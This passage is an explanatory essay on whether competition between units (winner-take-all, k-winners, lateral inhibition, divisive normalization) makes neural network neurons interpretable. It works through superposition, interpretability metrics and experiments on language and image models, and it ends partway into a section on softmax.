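# Does forcing competition between units make neural networks interpretable, and what does it cost?

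## Neurons, features and how a unit's meaning is measured

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Training, rather than a human designer, sets the weights that govern those computations, so an engineer can have every weight and still not know what the network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by looking for the parts of a network that carry a meaning and tracing how those parts combine to produce behaviour.

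In language models, many units, or neurons, respond to a mix of unrelated things. If each neuron responded to one recognisable property of the input, we could read a network by labelling its neurons and following the connections. One old idea for achieving this is to make the units in a layer compete, either by having a strongly active unit lower the output of the others or by letting only the few strongest through. We don't yet know whether competition gives neurons a single meaning or moves the rest of the information somewhere harder to see, or how much ability the network loses. To find out, we need to define fairly exactly what a neuron is and how its meaning is measured.

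### The MLP layer and the loss

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, which take text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and contain about two thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

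An MLP layer multiplies the vector h that enters it by a matrix W₁, which gives a much longer vector. It applies a nonlinear function σ to every entry of that longer vector, and then multiplies by a second matrix W₂ to get back to the original length:

a = σ(W₁h + b₁), output = W₂a + b₂

Each entry of a is the activation of one neuron in the layer. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron's row of W₁ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of W₂ is the vector it adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

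Training adjusts the weights to lower the next-token cross-entropy loss. For one token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. After the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, so the loss on that token is 0.02 if "eat" follows. If the model had split the probability evenly between "eat" and one other word, the loss would be 0.69 (ln 2), and with an even split among three words it would be 1.10 (ln 3). The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so making neurons readable to a person does not directly lower it.

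### Features and the axes of a layer

Researchers hope to read features off neurons, but the field has no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last definition while admitting that it is slightly circular. For most purposes, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". It is usually modelled as a direction in the space of activations. Feature i has a fixed vector wᵢ, and when features are present with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this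 linear model as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

A feature's direction need not line up with a neuron's axis. Whether there is reason to expect it to depends on the operations before and after the activation vector. If these are only matrix multiplications, one can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix M, such as a rotation, and fold M⁻¹ into the next layer's weights. This changes the coordinates but not the output, so there is no reason to expect features to align with the original coordinates. This is true of word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and of the residual stream.

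MLP activations are different because σ acts on each coordinate separately, as *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the same vector by 45° first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the space before a ReLU and back afterwards changes what the network computes. Such a space has a privileged basis, meaning that its coordinate axes differ from all other directions, and many researchers use the word "neuron" only for these axes. A privileged basis makes it plausible that features line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

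### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic. One explanation for the observation that units are polysemantic is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

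The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a case small enough to check by hand, with three features in two dimensions. The features' directions are 120° apart, for example w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2). The readout for each feature takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, at strength t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so recovery is exact. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the readout picks the right two features but at half their strength. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel, the activation vector is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features.

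So the arrangement helps only when features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this in toy networks given five features and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger spaces have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

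In the three-feature example, the first coordinate changes with every feature and the second with two of them. When features outnumber neurons, some sharing is unavoidable, so superposition implies polysemantic neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie on the two axes of a plane and both directions are rotated by 45°, to (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the other, and rotating back recovers both perfectly. As Shi and colleagues put it, polysemantic responses are a property of the coordinate system, whereas the overlaps that define superposition stay the same under any rotation.

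A count of polysemantic neurons does not measure superposition, because polysemanticity can have other causes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) list superposition as one possible cause, along with features that are orthogonal to one another but not aligned with individual neurons, and redundancy, which noise during training can encourage. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

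Some of what researchers count as polysemanticity may also come from neurons that detect a word's form. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) looked at neurons that fire for "bank" as both a lender and a riverside. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the overlap between different meanings of one word was consistently larger than the overlap between different words with the same meaning. A neuron that detects the word form "bank" has a simple description, so a metric that counts it as two compressed concepts overstates polysemanticity.

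### What competition should do to a feature

What competition could achieve depends on why neurons are polysemantic. If a layer's features are orthogonal to each other but at an angle to its neurons, rotating them to align with the neurons would make every neuron readable and need not sacrifice anything. A layer in superposition has more features than neurons, so giving each feature its own neuron means adding neurons or dropping features.

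The hope is that a penalty on spreading features across neurons will align each feature with a single neuron. In a layer of four neurons, a feature of strength 2 produces the activations (2, 0, 0, 0) if it is stored on one neuron, and (1, 1, 1, 1), a vector of the same length, if it is spread evenly. If only the strongest neuron's activation is let through, with ties broken at random, the first vector is unchanged, but the second keeps only a single 1, which halves its length and changes its direction. Softer rules work in a similar way. The activation function that Elhage and colleagues designed for language models leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly unchanged and cuts (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. Later layers then receive a weak or distorted version of any feature that is spread out, which raises the loss, so training should move the feature towards one neuron.

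This argument gives a reason for a feature not to be spread across many neurons. Interpreting a neuron also requires that it represent few features, but the argument alone gives no reason why a neuron shouldn't represent many features that rarely appear at the same time.

Competition is also narrower than sparsity, which only means that few neurons are active on each input. Suppose three neurons have activations 3, 2 and 1. A fixed threshold of 1.5 gives (3, 2, 0), and so does a rule that keeps the two largest. If the third activation rises to 4, the threshold gives (3, 2, 4), leaving the first two neurons unchanged. The keep-two rule gives (3, 0, 4), setting the second neuron to zero even though its own input did not change. This rule is competitive because each neuron's output depends on the other neurons' activations.

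An L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the summed absolute activations to the training loss, does not make neurons compete either. During training it pushes the weights towards values that leave few neurons active, but afterwards each neuron's output depends only on its own input. Bricken and colleagues used such a penalty to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sparse sum of learned directions. A threshold, a penalty and a competitive rule can all produce the same average number of active neurons, so a finding about sparse activations is not necessarily a finding about competition.

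### How researchers measure a unit's meaning

Four measures carry most of the evidence on whether units have single meanings, and each can go wrong in its own way.

**Human judgement.** The simplest method is to run a large amount of text through the network, collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, and ask a person whether they have anything in common. The study of softmax linear units relied on a blinded version of this method. However, the strongest activations can be unrepresentative. Gurnee and colleagues examined a neuron in a 70-million-parameter model that fires on a wide variety of unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors". Yet 16 of its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens of text show the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A person who saw only those 20 examples would conclude that the neuron detects parts of German words.

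The choice of text also matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an earlier language model, one neuron showed a pattern involving song titles on one dataset, but the pattern was absent from its top sentences in a set of 58,645 from Wikipedia. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the units of transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer. The neurons were about as coherent as the transcoder units at the top of the activation range, but noticeably less coherent across the full range.

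**AutoInterp scoring.** AutoInterp uses a language model instead of a person, which makes it feasible to score thousands of units. The model reads passages that activate a unit and writes a description. A model given only that description then predicts the unit's behaviour on new passages. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions of the prediction task. In simulation, the scoring model estimates the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true values. In detection, it identifies which whole passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked as activating the unit are marked correctly. Korznikov and colleagues use a form of detection. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini describes the top contexts and then classifies 20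 held-out examples, 10 that activate the neuron and 10 that don't. The score is the average accuracy, so guessing earns 0.5.

An explanation can score highly and still describe a neuron poorly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and wrote test sentences aimed at the explanations' weak points. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the strings that made it fire fitted the explanation. Changing a neuron's activation had little or no effect on the behaviour that its explanation implied it should control. The scoring method can miss such errors. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but not on "2001", and its explanation reads "2000 and 2001". A scoring set of ten passages, five with top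 activations and five chosen at random, will almost never contain "2001", so the error is unlikely to lower the score.

Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on a unit's top activating examples tend to be specific but fail on weaker activations, while explanations based on the whole range of activations can be too broad to be informative. They also describe a unit in a sparse autoencoder that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Such a unit scores badly even though its effect on the output is fairly clear.

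An AutoInterp score is hard to trust without a comparison model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and in many settings the resulting units scored about as well as units from a trained model. The units from random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, which is easy to describe and involves no learned computation. This result concerns autoencoder units and may not carry over exactly to neurons.

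In **k-sparse probing**, the researcher picks a concept in advance. Gurnee and colleagues then train a linear classifier, the probe, to predict from a layer's activations whether the concept is present, using at most k neurons. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, use a simple selection method. They take the k neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe identifies). A high F1 at k = 1 means that a single neuron is enough to detect the concept. If F1 rises only as k grows, the concept may be spread across several neurons.

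Herbst and colleagues take accurate prediction at k = 1 to suggest that the neuron is monosemantic for the concept. That seems too generous as a general rule, because the probe only tests whether a neuron separates the chosen positives from the chosen negatives, and the dataset may lack other inputs that activate it. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished a compound such as "prime factors" from its separate words, but the same neurons also fired on various unrelated sequences in wider text. Another neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles made up less than half of its activations and section headings made up the rest.

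Shabalin and Piotrowski report a more extreme case. They probed neurons for 1,500 two-word phrases, and the selected neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the chance that a random example with the phrase ranks above a random example without it. But the example that activated the selected neuron most strongly contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases.

A low score at k = 1 is ambiguous too. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A single-neuron probe would then do badly and a three-neuron probe well, as in superposition, even though each of the three neurons represents only one concept.

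**Circuit size, faithfulness and completeness.** A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that together account for some behaviour. If neurons carry clean meanings, one would expect a few of them to be enough for a given prediction. Korznikov and colleagues rank neurons by their causal effect on the probability of the predicted token and add them to the circuit until two ratios are satisfactory:

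faithfulness F = P(circuit) / P(full), completeness C = P(ablated) / P(full)

P(full) is the full model's probability for the token. P(circuit) is the probability with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, and P(ablated) is the probability with the circuit's own neurons set to zero. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness (F) of 1 and a completeness (C) of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. For the prompt about Jack, the full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. If the circuit alone gives it 0.93, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. If the probability is 0.20 with the circuit's neurons set to zero, its completeness is about 0.2.

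High faithfulness with a high completeness figure means that the circuit is enough to do the task, but the rest of the network can also do it without the circuit. Good values on both measures don't prove that the circuit is the true one. Korznikov and colleagues call faithfulness metrics proxies because nobody knows the true circuit in ordinary models. F can also exceed 1 when the zeroed neurons were, on balance, suppressing the answer. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may capture only part of the underlying computation.

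Competition also makes circuit size weaker evidence of interpretability. If a layer lets only k neurons fire at each token, at most k neurons per layer and token can contribute to the prediction. Circuits therefore shrink partly because of the rule itself, whatever the neurons mean. A small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons, and ruling this out requires checking what else those neurons respond to.

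## Winner-take-all and k-winners learning

In the oldest form of competition, only one unit responds to each input. Christoph von der Malsburg, Stephen Grossberg, and David Rumelhart and David Zipser developed versions of it in the 1970s and 1980s, and the method became known as competitive learning. It needs no labels or task. It groups inputs by similarity alone, with each unit responding to one group.

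### One winner per input

Each unit i has a weight vector wᵢ with as many entries as the input x. In the standard algorithm, as set out by Mozer, in *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning*, every input triggers three steps:

1. Compute the distance between x and each unit's weight vector.
2. Make the closest unit the winner, with output yᵢ = 1, and give all the others an output of 0.
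3. Move the winner's weights part of the way towards x, and leave the other units' weights alone.

The third step is the learning rule:

Δwᵢ = ε yᵢ (x − wᵢ)

ε is the step size. For example, two units have weights w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), the input x is (0.8, 0.6) and ε is 0.5. The input is 0.63 from w₁ and 0.89 from w₂, so unit 1 wins. (Some versions instead pick the unit with the largest dot product, which is also unit 1 here, by 0.8 to 0.6. The two criteria always agree when the weight vectors have equal lengths.) The difference x − w₁ is (−0.2, 0.6), and half of it is (−0.1, 0.3), so w₁ moves to (0.9, 0.3) while w₂ stays the same. Now w₁ is 0.32 from the input, and unit 1 will win similar inputs more easily.

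A unit's weights stop drifting when wᵢ equals the average of the inputs that the unit wins, because the steps (x − wᵢ) then cancel out. Competitive learning is therefore essentially the k-means clustering algorithm run one example at a time. Each unit comes to represent a prototype, the centre of one group of inputs.

A winner-take-all network is in one sense easy to interpret, because only one unit is active and its weight vector is itself a typical input that a person can look at. Mozer gives ease of analysis as a reason for wanting such codes, but the paper's experiments measure how well they compress an image, so their ease of analysis remains an untested assumption.

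A prototype also may not match a category that a person would choose. Suppose two units divide up the twelve possible images of one full-length line, horizontal or vertical, on a six-by-six grid. If the units split the lines by orientation, the squared distances from images to prototypes sum to 60. If each unit takes three horizontals and three verticals, the sum is 54. The mixed grouping is the better clustering because every horizontal line shares a pixel with every vertical line, while parallel lines share none. With this grouping, knowing which unit won doesn't help a person work out whether the line was horizontal or vertical.

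### Why prototypes are a poor code for parts

The more serious limitation appears when inputs are made of several parts. *Pre-integration lateral inhibition enhances unsupervised learning* (Spratling and Johnson, 2002) uses a standard test, the bars problem, in its original form. Each image is an 8 × 8 grid in which each of 16 bars (eight horizontal and eight vertical) appears independently with probability 1/8. Sixteen units, one per bar, could describe every image if several of them could be active together. If only one unit can be active, the layer needs a separate unit for each of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of bars. With fewer units, each prototype is an average over images that contain different bars.

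One-winner codes also hide similarity. Two images that share two of their three bars may have different winners, and then the output doesn't show that they have anything in common. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*, compares such a code to a keyboard, where every letter has its own key. Such a code is quick to learn from and its items never interfere with each other, but it can represent only as many states as it has units, and nothing learned about one state carries over to another.

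Mozer keeps the single winner but repeats the competition in a sequence of pools. Suppose the inputs are the four corners of a rectangle, (±1, ±0.5). A pool of two units learns the weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so its winner shows whether the input is on the left or right, but not whether it is at the top or bottom. Subtracting the winner's weights from the input leaves (0, ±0.5), and a second pool trained on these remainders separates top from bottom. Without the subtraction, independent pools often learn to divide the inputs in the same way. With s pools of two units, 2s units can distinguish up to 2ˢ inputs, while a single pool would need 2ˢ units.

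### Several winners at once

A more direct solution is to let k units win. The k-winners algorithm computes every unit's response, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and only the winners learn. With 16 units, increasing k from one to two raises the number of possible sets of winners from 16 to 120.

Spratling and Johnson object that k-winners learning suits only tasks in which every input needs the same number of active units. In the bars problem, images contain two bars on average, so k = 2 is the natural choice, but only 29% of images contain exactly two. About 39% contain fewer, so the rule selects a unit whose bar is absent, and about 32% contain more, so it silences a unit whose bar is present.

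Lateral inhibition avoids a fixed k. Each unit subtracts q times the other units' outputs from its own response. If two units would respond at 1.0 and 0.8 without inhibition, and q is 0.5, they settle at 0.8 and 0.4. With q at 0.9 and no outputs below zero, they settle at 1.0 and 0, which is winner-take-all. The right q for a pair of units depends on what they detect. If they detect the same bar, only one should fire, but units for different bars should be free to fire together.

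In 1990 Földiák proposed a network that learns these strengths. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection between units that are active at the same time. The inhibitory connections in this network follow an anti-Hebbian rule, in which joint activity strengthens the inhibition instead. Spratling and Johnson give the rule as

Δqₖⱼ = β (yₖyⱼ − p²)

where β is the learning rate and p is the probability of each pattern, here 1/8. Two independent units that each fire an eighth of the time fire together with probability p² = 1/64, or about 0.016. If both detect the same bar, the product yₖyⱼ averages 0.125, so the inhibition between them grows until they stop duplicating each other. If they detect different bars, the product averages 0.016 and the inhibition stays where it is on average. The rule thus removes correlations between pairs of units, whereas k-winners only limits how many are active.

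The network also has Hebbian connections from the input, which pick out parts that often occur together, and an adjustable threshold that keeps each unit's activity low. Földiák reports that simulations suggest all three components together produce a sparse code with little loss of information. Familiar patterns activate fewer units than rare ones. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* later proved that a related network approximates the best linear model of its inputs under limits on how often units fire and how correlated they are.

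One weakness of the anti-Hebbian rule is that when two units fire together, their activity alone is not enough to determine whether the inhibition is too weak or the input really contains two features. Földiák's rule resolves this by assuming p in advance. Spratling and Johnson argue that it therefore works only where all patterns are equally common and all pairs of units are active together equally often. The features of ordinary text and photographs do not come close to meeting these conditions.

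In their alternative, units compete for inputs instead of outputs. An active unit blocks the pixels it relies on from reaching other units, which can still respond to the remaining pixels. In all 25 training runs on the bars problem, each bar ended up with its own unit. One trained network failed on 13 of 100,000 new images.

This comes close to a direct measurement of single meaning, because the experimenters designed the features and could check each unit against them. A bar counted as represented only if exactly one unit's total weight from that bar's pixels was at least twice its total weight from any other bar's pixels. The test is easy, though, because there are 16 features and at least 16 units, so no unit has to represent more than one feature. When the network had 32 units, most of the spare ones never came to represent any pattern. We have no list of features for a language model,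 which, if the superposition hypothesis is right, has fewer neurons than features.

Measuring sparsity cannot replace this kind of check. Földiák points out that a code built from random subsets of units can be exactly as sparse as one in which every unit has a meaning. For instance, if we assign each of 120 unrelated items its own pair out of 16 units, every item activates only an eighth of the units, but each unit fires for 15 unrelated items.

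### Gradients and dead units

The networks described so far learn by local rules. Modern networks learn by backpropagation, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts all the weights together. A k-winners step can sit inside such a network as a TopK layer, with output

yᵢ = mᵢaᵢ

where aᵢ is a unit's activation before the competition, and mᵢ is 1 for the k largest activations and 0 for the rest.

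The winners pass gradients back unchanged, and the losers pass back nothing. In the earlier keep-two example, (3, 2, 4) becomes (3, 0, 4). If the loss has gradient (0.1, −0.5, 0.2) with respect to the output, the gradient with respect to the activations is (0.1, 0, 0.2). Increasing the second unit's output would have lowered the loss more than an equal change to either of the other outputs, but the unit receives no gradient. The choice of winners contributes no gradient either, because a small change in the activations usually leaves the winners the same. When the winners do change, the output jumps. If the second activation rises from 2.99 to 3.01, the output goes from (3, 0, 4) to (0, 3.01, 4).

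One solution is a straight-through estimator, which uses the hard choice to compute the output and a smooth substitute to compute gradients. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models with k-winner layers. The substitute is a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and its temperature is the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th scores. For scores of 4, 3 and 2 with k = 2, the gap is 1 and the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The third unit is switched off in the forward pass but still receives some gradient, so training can switch it back on. However, the gradient belongs to a slightly different function from the one the network computes.

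Without such a route, a unit that never wins never changes. Suppose we add a third unit with weights (−1, 0) to the earlier two-unit example, and all the inputs have positive coordinates. Unit 3 is further than unit 1 from every input, so it never wins and its weights stay fixed. Such units are called dead units. A network with many of them has fewer working units to represent its features, which leaves more features for each working unit to represent.

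There are several remedies:

- **Leaky learning**, which Mozer credits to Rumelhart and Zipser, gives the losing units a small share of the update, so they drift towards the inputs until they start to win some.
- **Boosting** raises the selection score of units that have won too rarely. A unit with activation 2 loses to one with activation 3, but if its score is multiplied by 1.6 it wins with 3.2. The boost affects only who wins, and the unit still outputs 2.
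- **Resampling** gives a dead unit new weights, often based on inputs that the network currently represents badly.

Mozer prefers to add an error term that penalises units for winning more or less often than an equal share. The term's step size starts at 0.005 and falls by 0.0001 every 100 trials, so it reaches zero after about 5,000 of the 125,000 training trials. Mozer phases the term out on the grounds that equal use should not be part of the final solution. This seems important for interpretability. If a feature occurs in 1% of inputs, and boosting keeps its unit winning on 10% of them, at least nine in ten of the unit's wins must come from inputs without the feature. Leaving a remedy for dead units on too long can therefore make active units polysemantic.

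### Competition in supervised image networks

Researchers have since applied these ideas to image classifiers, often with the stated aim of interpretability. In *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022) modified the first six blocks of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Alongside the usual classification loss, training rewards the average of the strongest 10% of activations at each image position and penalises the average of the rest, with the penalty weighted a tenth as heavily as the reward. They call this Hebbian and anti-Hebbian, although it suppresses weak units, whereas Földiák's rule decorrelates pairs of units. The blocks also divide each activation by the pooled activity of the layer and set weak results to zero.

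Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.5% to 87.3%, while accuracy on images with heavy random noise rose from 26.6% to 64.0%. The paper opens with the criticism that ordinary networks give no insight into the features they extract, but its experiments measure only accuracy, sparsity and robustness. None of them examined what the units respond to, so the link from sparsity to interpretability remains an assumption.

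*DISCOVER* (Panousis and Chatzis, 2023) is the more useful case because it did try to measure interpretability. Its networks use local winner-take-all, which divides a layer into blocks of U units and picks one winner per block. The winner passes on its response, which can be negative, and the others output zero, so 1/U of the layer's units are always active. Earlier work had credited local winner-take-all networks with benefits such as compression and robustness to adversarial attacks.

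The competition in *DISCOVER* is random. A softmax over the block's responses gives each unit's probability of winning, and the network draws the winner from those probabilities. In a block of two with responses 2 and 1, the stronger unit wins 73% of the time. Training uses a straight-through method to get gradients past the draw, plus a term that pushes the winning probabilities to be more equal. At test time the network runs four draws and averages the class scores. The randomness makes the units a little harder to interpret, since the same image can activate different units on different runs.

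Panousis and Chatzis replaced the usual nonlinearity with these blocks in two sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, and in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, keeping the number of parameters the same. They trained the transformers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, and ResNet-18 on Places365, a dataset of scenes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each block size.

| Network | No competition | U = 2 | U = 4 | U = 8 | U = 12 | U = 16 | U = 24 |
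|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny (5M parameters) | 72.2 | 72.5 | – | 71.7 | – | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| DeiT-Small (22M parameters) | 77.0 | 77.3 | – | – | 77.0 | 76.7 | – |
| ResNet-18 | 52.25 | 53.9 | 51.0 | 49.5 | – | – | – |

Competition in blocks of two doesn't reduce accuracy and may improve it slightly. With one unit in 24 active, DeiT-Tiny loses only 1.7 points. ResNet-18 loses more, 2.75 points with one unit in eight active. The transformer comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the competitive versions were trained without some of the standard image augmentations. They did better without them, whereas ordinary DeiT networks do worse.

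To label units, Panousis and Chatzis adapted CLIP-Dissect. The method runs a set of probe images through the network and records each unit's activation on every image. It then uses CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image, to score every image against every phrase in a long list. It gives each unit the phrase whose scores best match the unit's activations.

They report two numerical tests of the labels. The first uses the cosine similarity of text embeddings to compare the labels of DeiT-Tiny's last-layer units with the true class names. When both networks used the same matching function, the competitive version (U = 16) scored higher in all eight combinations of probe images and phrase list, on both text encoders they tried. But the gains were small, ranging from 0.0004 to 0.042 on scores of around 0.6 with CLIP's own text encoder. When the competitive network used a second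 matching function, it scored lower in 3 of the 16 comparisons.

The second test counts how many units receive exactly the right class name. The headline result, a "staggering" improvement of 10 points on one probe set, compares a competitive DeiT-Small (56.1%) with a conventional ResNet-50 (46.2%), which has a different architecture. On the same images, the conventional DeiT-Tiny scored 53.0% and its competitive versions scored 53.1% and 50.8%. Averaged over four probe sets, the conventional DeiT-Tiny scored 78.00% and the competitive versions 78.05% and 78.30%, which is practically no difference. The test also applies only to the classification layer, whose units are trained to stand for classes, so it cannot show whether competition gave the hidden units a single meaning.

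The main evidence that competition makes the hidden units easier to interpret is that fewer of them are active, which leaves fewer to inspect. In DeiT-Tiny's last MLP layer, 48 of 768 units are active on each image when U = 16, compared with an average of 98% in the conventional network. Part of this difference arises because the conventional network uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output is slightly negative for most negative inputs and rarely exactly zero, so nearly every unit counts as active. In the example image that Panousis and Chatzis discuss, the weakest "active" units in the conventional network all have values at or near −0.17, the lowest GELU can produce, and most people would consider them inactive.

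Some labels in that example fit the picture, which seems to show a white, furry animal, better than others. With U = 16, the three strongest units are labeled "fluffy/white appearance", "large/fluffy white dog" and "large/fluffy white dog" again, but with U = 8, the second strongest is labeled "a cucumber plant". Labels can also depend on the matching function. For another image, the strongest unit is labeled "Belgian Malinois" (a breed of dog) under one function and "ferret" under two others. CLIP-Dissect gives every unit its best-matching phrase, so even a unit that responds to dogs, cucumbers and buses would get one label.

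## Divisive normalization and softmax

Winner-take-all and k-winners rules silence the losing units, while softer rules keep every unit active but shrink its output when other units are active. The best-known soft rule, divisive normalization, comes from neuroscience. David Heeger's 1992 paper *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex* proposed that cells in a cat's primary visual cortex inhibit one another, which adjusts their responses to the contrast of the image. Neuroscientists have since applied the model to smell, hearing, attention, working memory and decision-making, according to *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication*.

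### The normalization equation

In its standard form, the response of unit j is

Rⱼ = γ Dⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ)

Dⱼ is the unit's drive, the response its own input would produce without competition. The sum runs over the normalization pool, a group of units that normally includes j itself. γ sets the largest possible response. σ prevents division by zero and sets the drive at which a unit reaches half its maximum response when no other unit is active. The exponent n, which averages about 2 in the primary visual cortex, exaggerates differences between drives. Many versions also give each member of the pool its own weight, so that some neighbours suppress a unit more than others.

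With γ = 1, σ = 1 and n = 2, a unit with a drive of 1 responds at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 when its neighbours are inactive. If one neighbour has a drive of 5, the unit's response falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 25) = 0.04, while the neighbour's response is 0.93, only slightly below the 0.96 it would reach alone. The outcome is close to winner-take-all because one drive is much stronger than the other. Two units with equal drives of 5 would each respond at 0.49.

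In this example, the exponent sharpens the responses. Units that share a pool have the same denominator, so dividing by it doesn't change the ratio between their responses. Squaring the drives makes that ratio 1 to 25. With n = 1 it would be 1 to 5, the same as the ratio of the drives.

### What normalization is for in a brain

One proposed purpose of normalization is gain control, which keeps responses within a usable range when the input gets stronger or weaker. In the example with drives of 5 and 1, the responses are 0.93 and 0.04. Doubling both drives, as a higher-contrast image might, changes the responses to 0.95 and 0.04. They still show which unit matches the image better, but they lose most of the information about contrast.

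A second proposal is that normalization makes neurons' responses more independent of one another. Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, passed natural images through pairs of filters that detect edges at different angles and positions. The two responses were roughly uncorrelated, but a strong response from one filter predicted a strong response of either sign from the other. They modelled the variance of each filter's response as a constant plus a weighted sum of its neighbours' squared responses. Dividing each squared response by this variance removed much of the dependence. They fitted the weights to natural images and sounds, not to recordings from neurons, yet the model reproduced several nonlinear behaviours of cells in the visual cortex and the auditory nerve.

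But normalization doesn't make filter responses fully independent. Sinz and Bethge (2013), in *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images*, compared it with the best possible rescaling of the same responses and found that it left substantial redundancy. Letting σ adapt to recent contrast brought normalization close to the optimum. In models with few dimensions, normalization can increase dependence, according to work reviewed in *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments*.

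Even complete statistical independence would not ensure that each unit has one meaning. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features. If the features are independent and have the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the two neurons are also independent. The same is true for any rotation of the features. *Natural Image Coding in V1* cites a result of Maxwell's that only Gaussian distributions keep their coordinates independent under every rotation.

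That result counts against the idea that reducing redundancy produces readable units. After linear filters remove the correlations from natural images, the remaining distribution is roughly the same in every direction but not Gaussian. Sinz and Bethge show that the best rescaling makes it Gaussian. If normalization fully achieved this, the responses would have identical statistics along every axis, so those statistics would give no reason to read one set of axes rather than another.

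*Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* also lists easier interpretation of neural signals as a benefit, but this means interpretation by other brain regions. Those regions can combine signals from a whole population, so they don't need each cell to have a single meaning.

### Softmax and the normalization layers

Softmax is a special case of the same equation:

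softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

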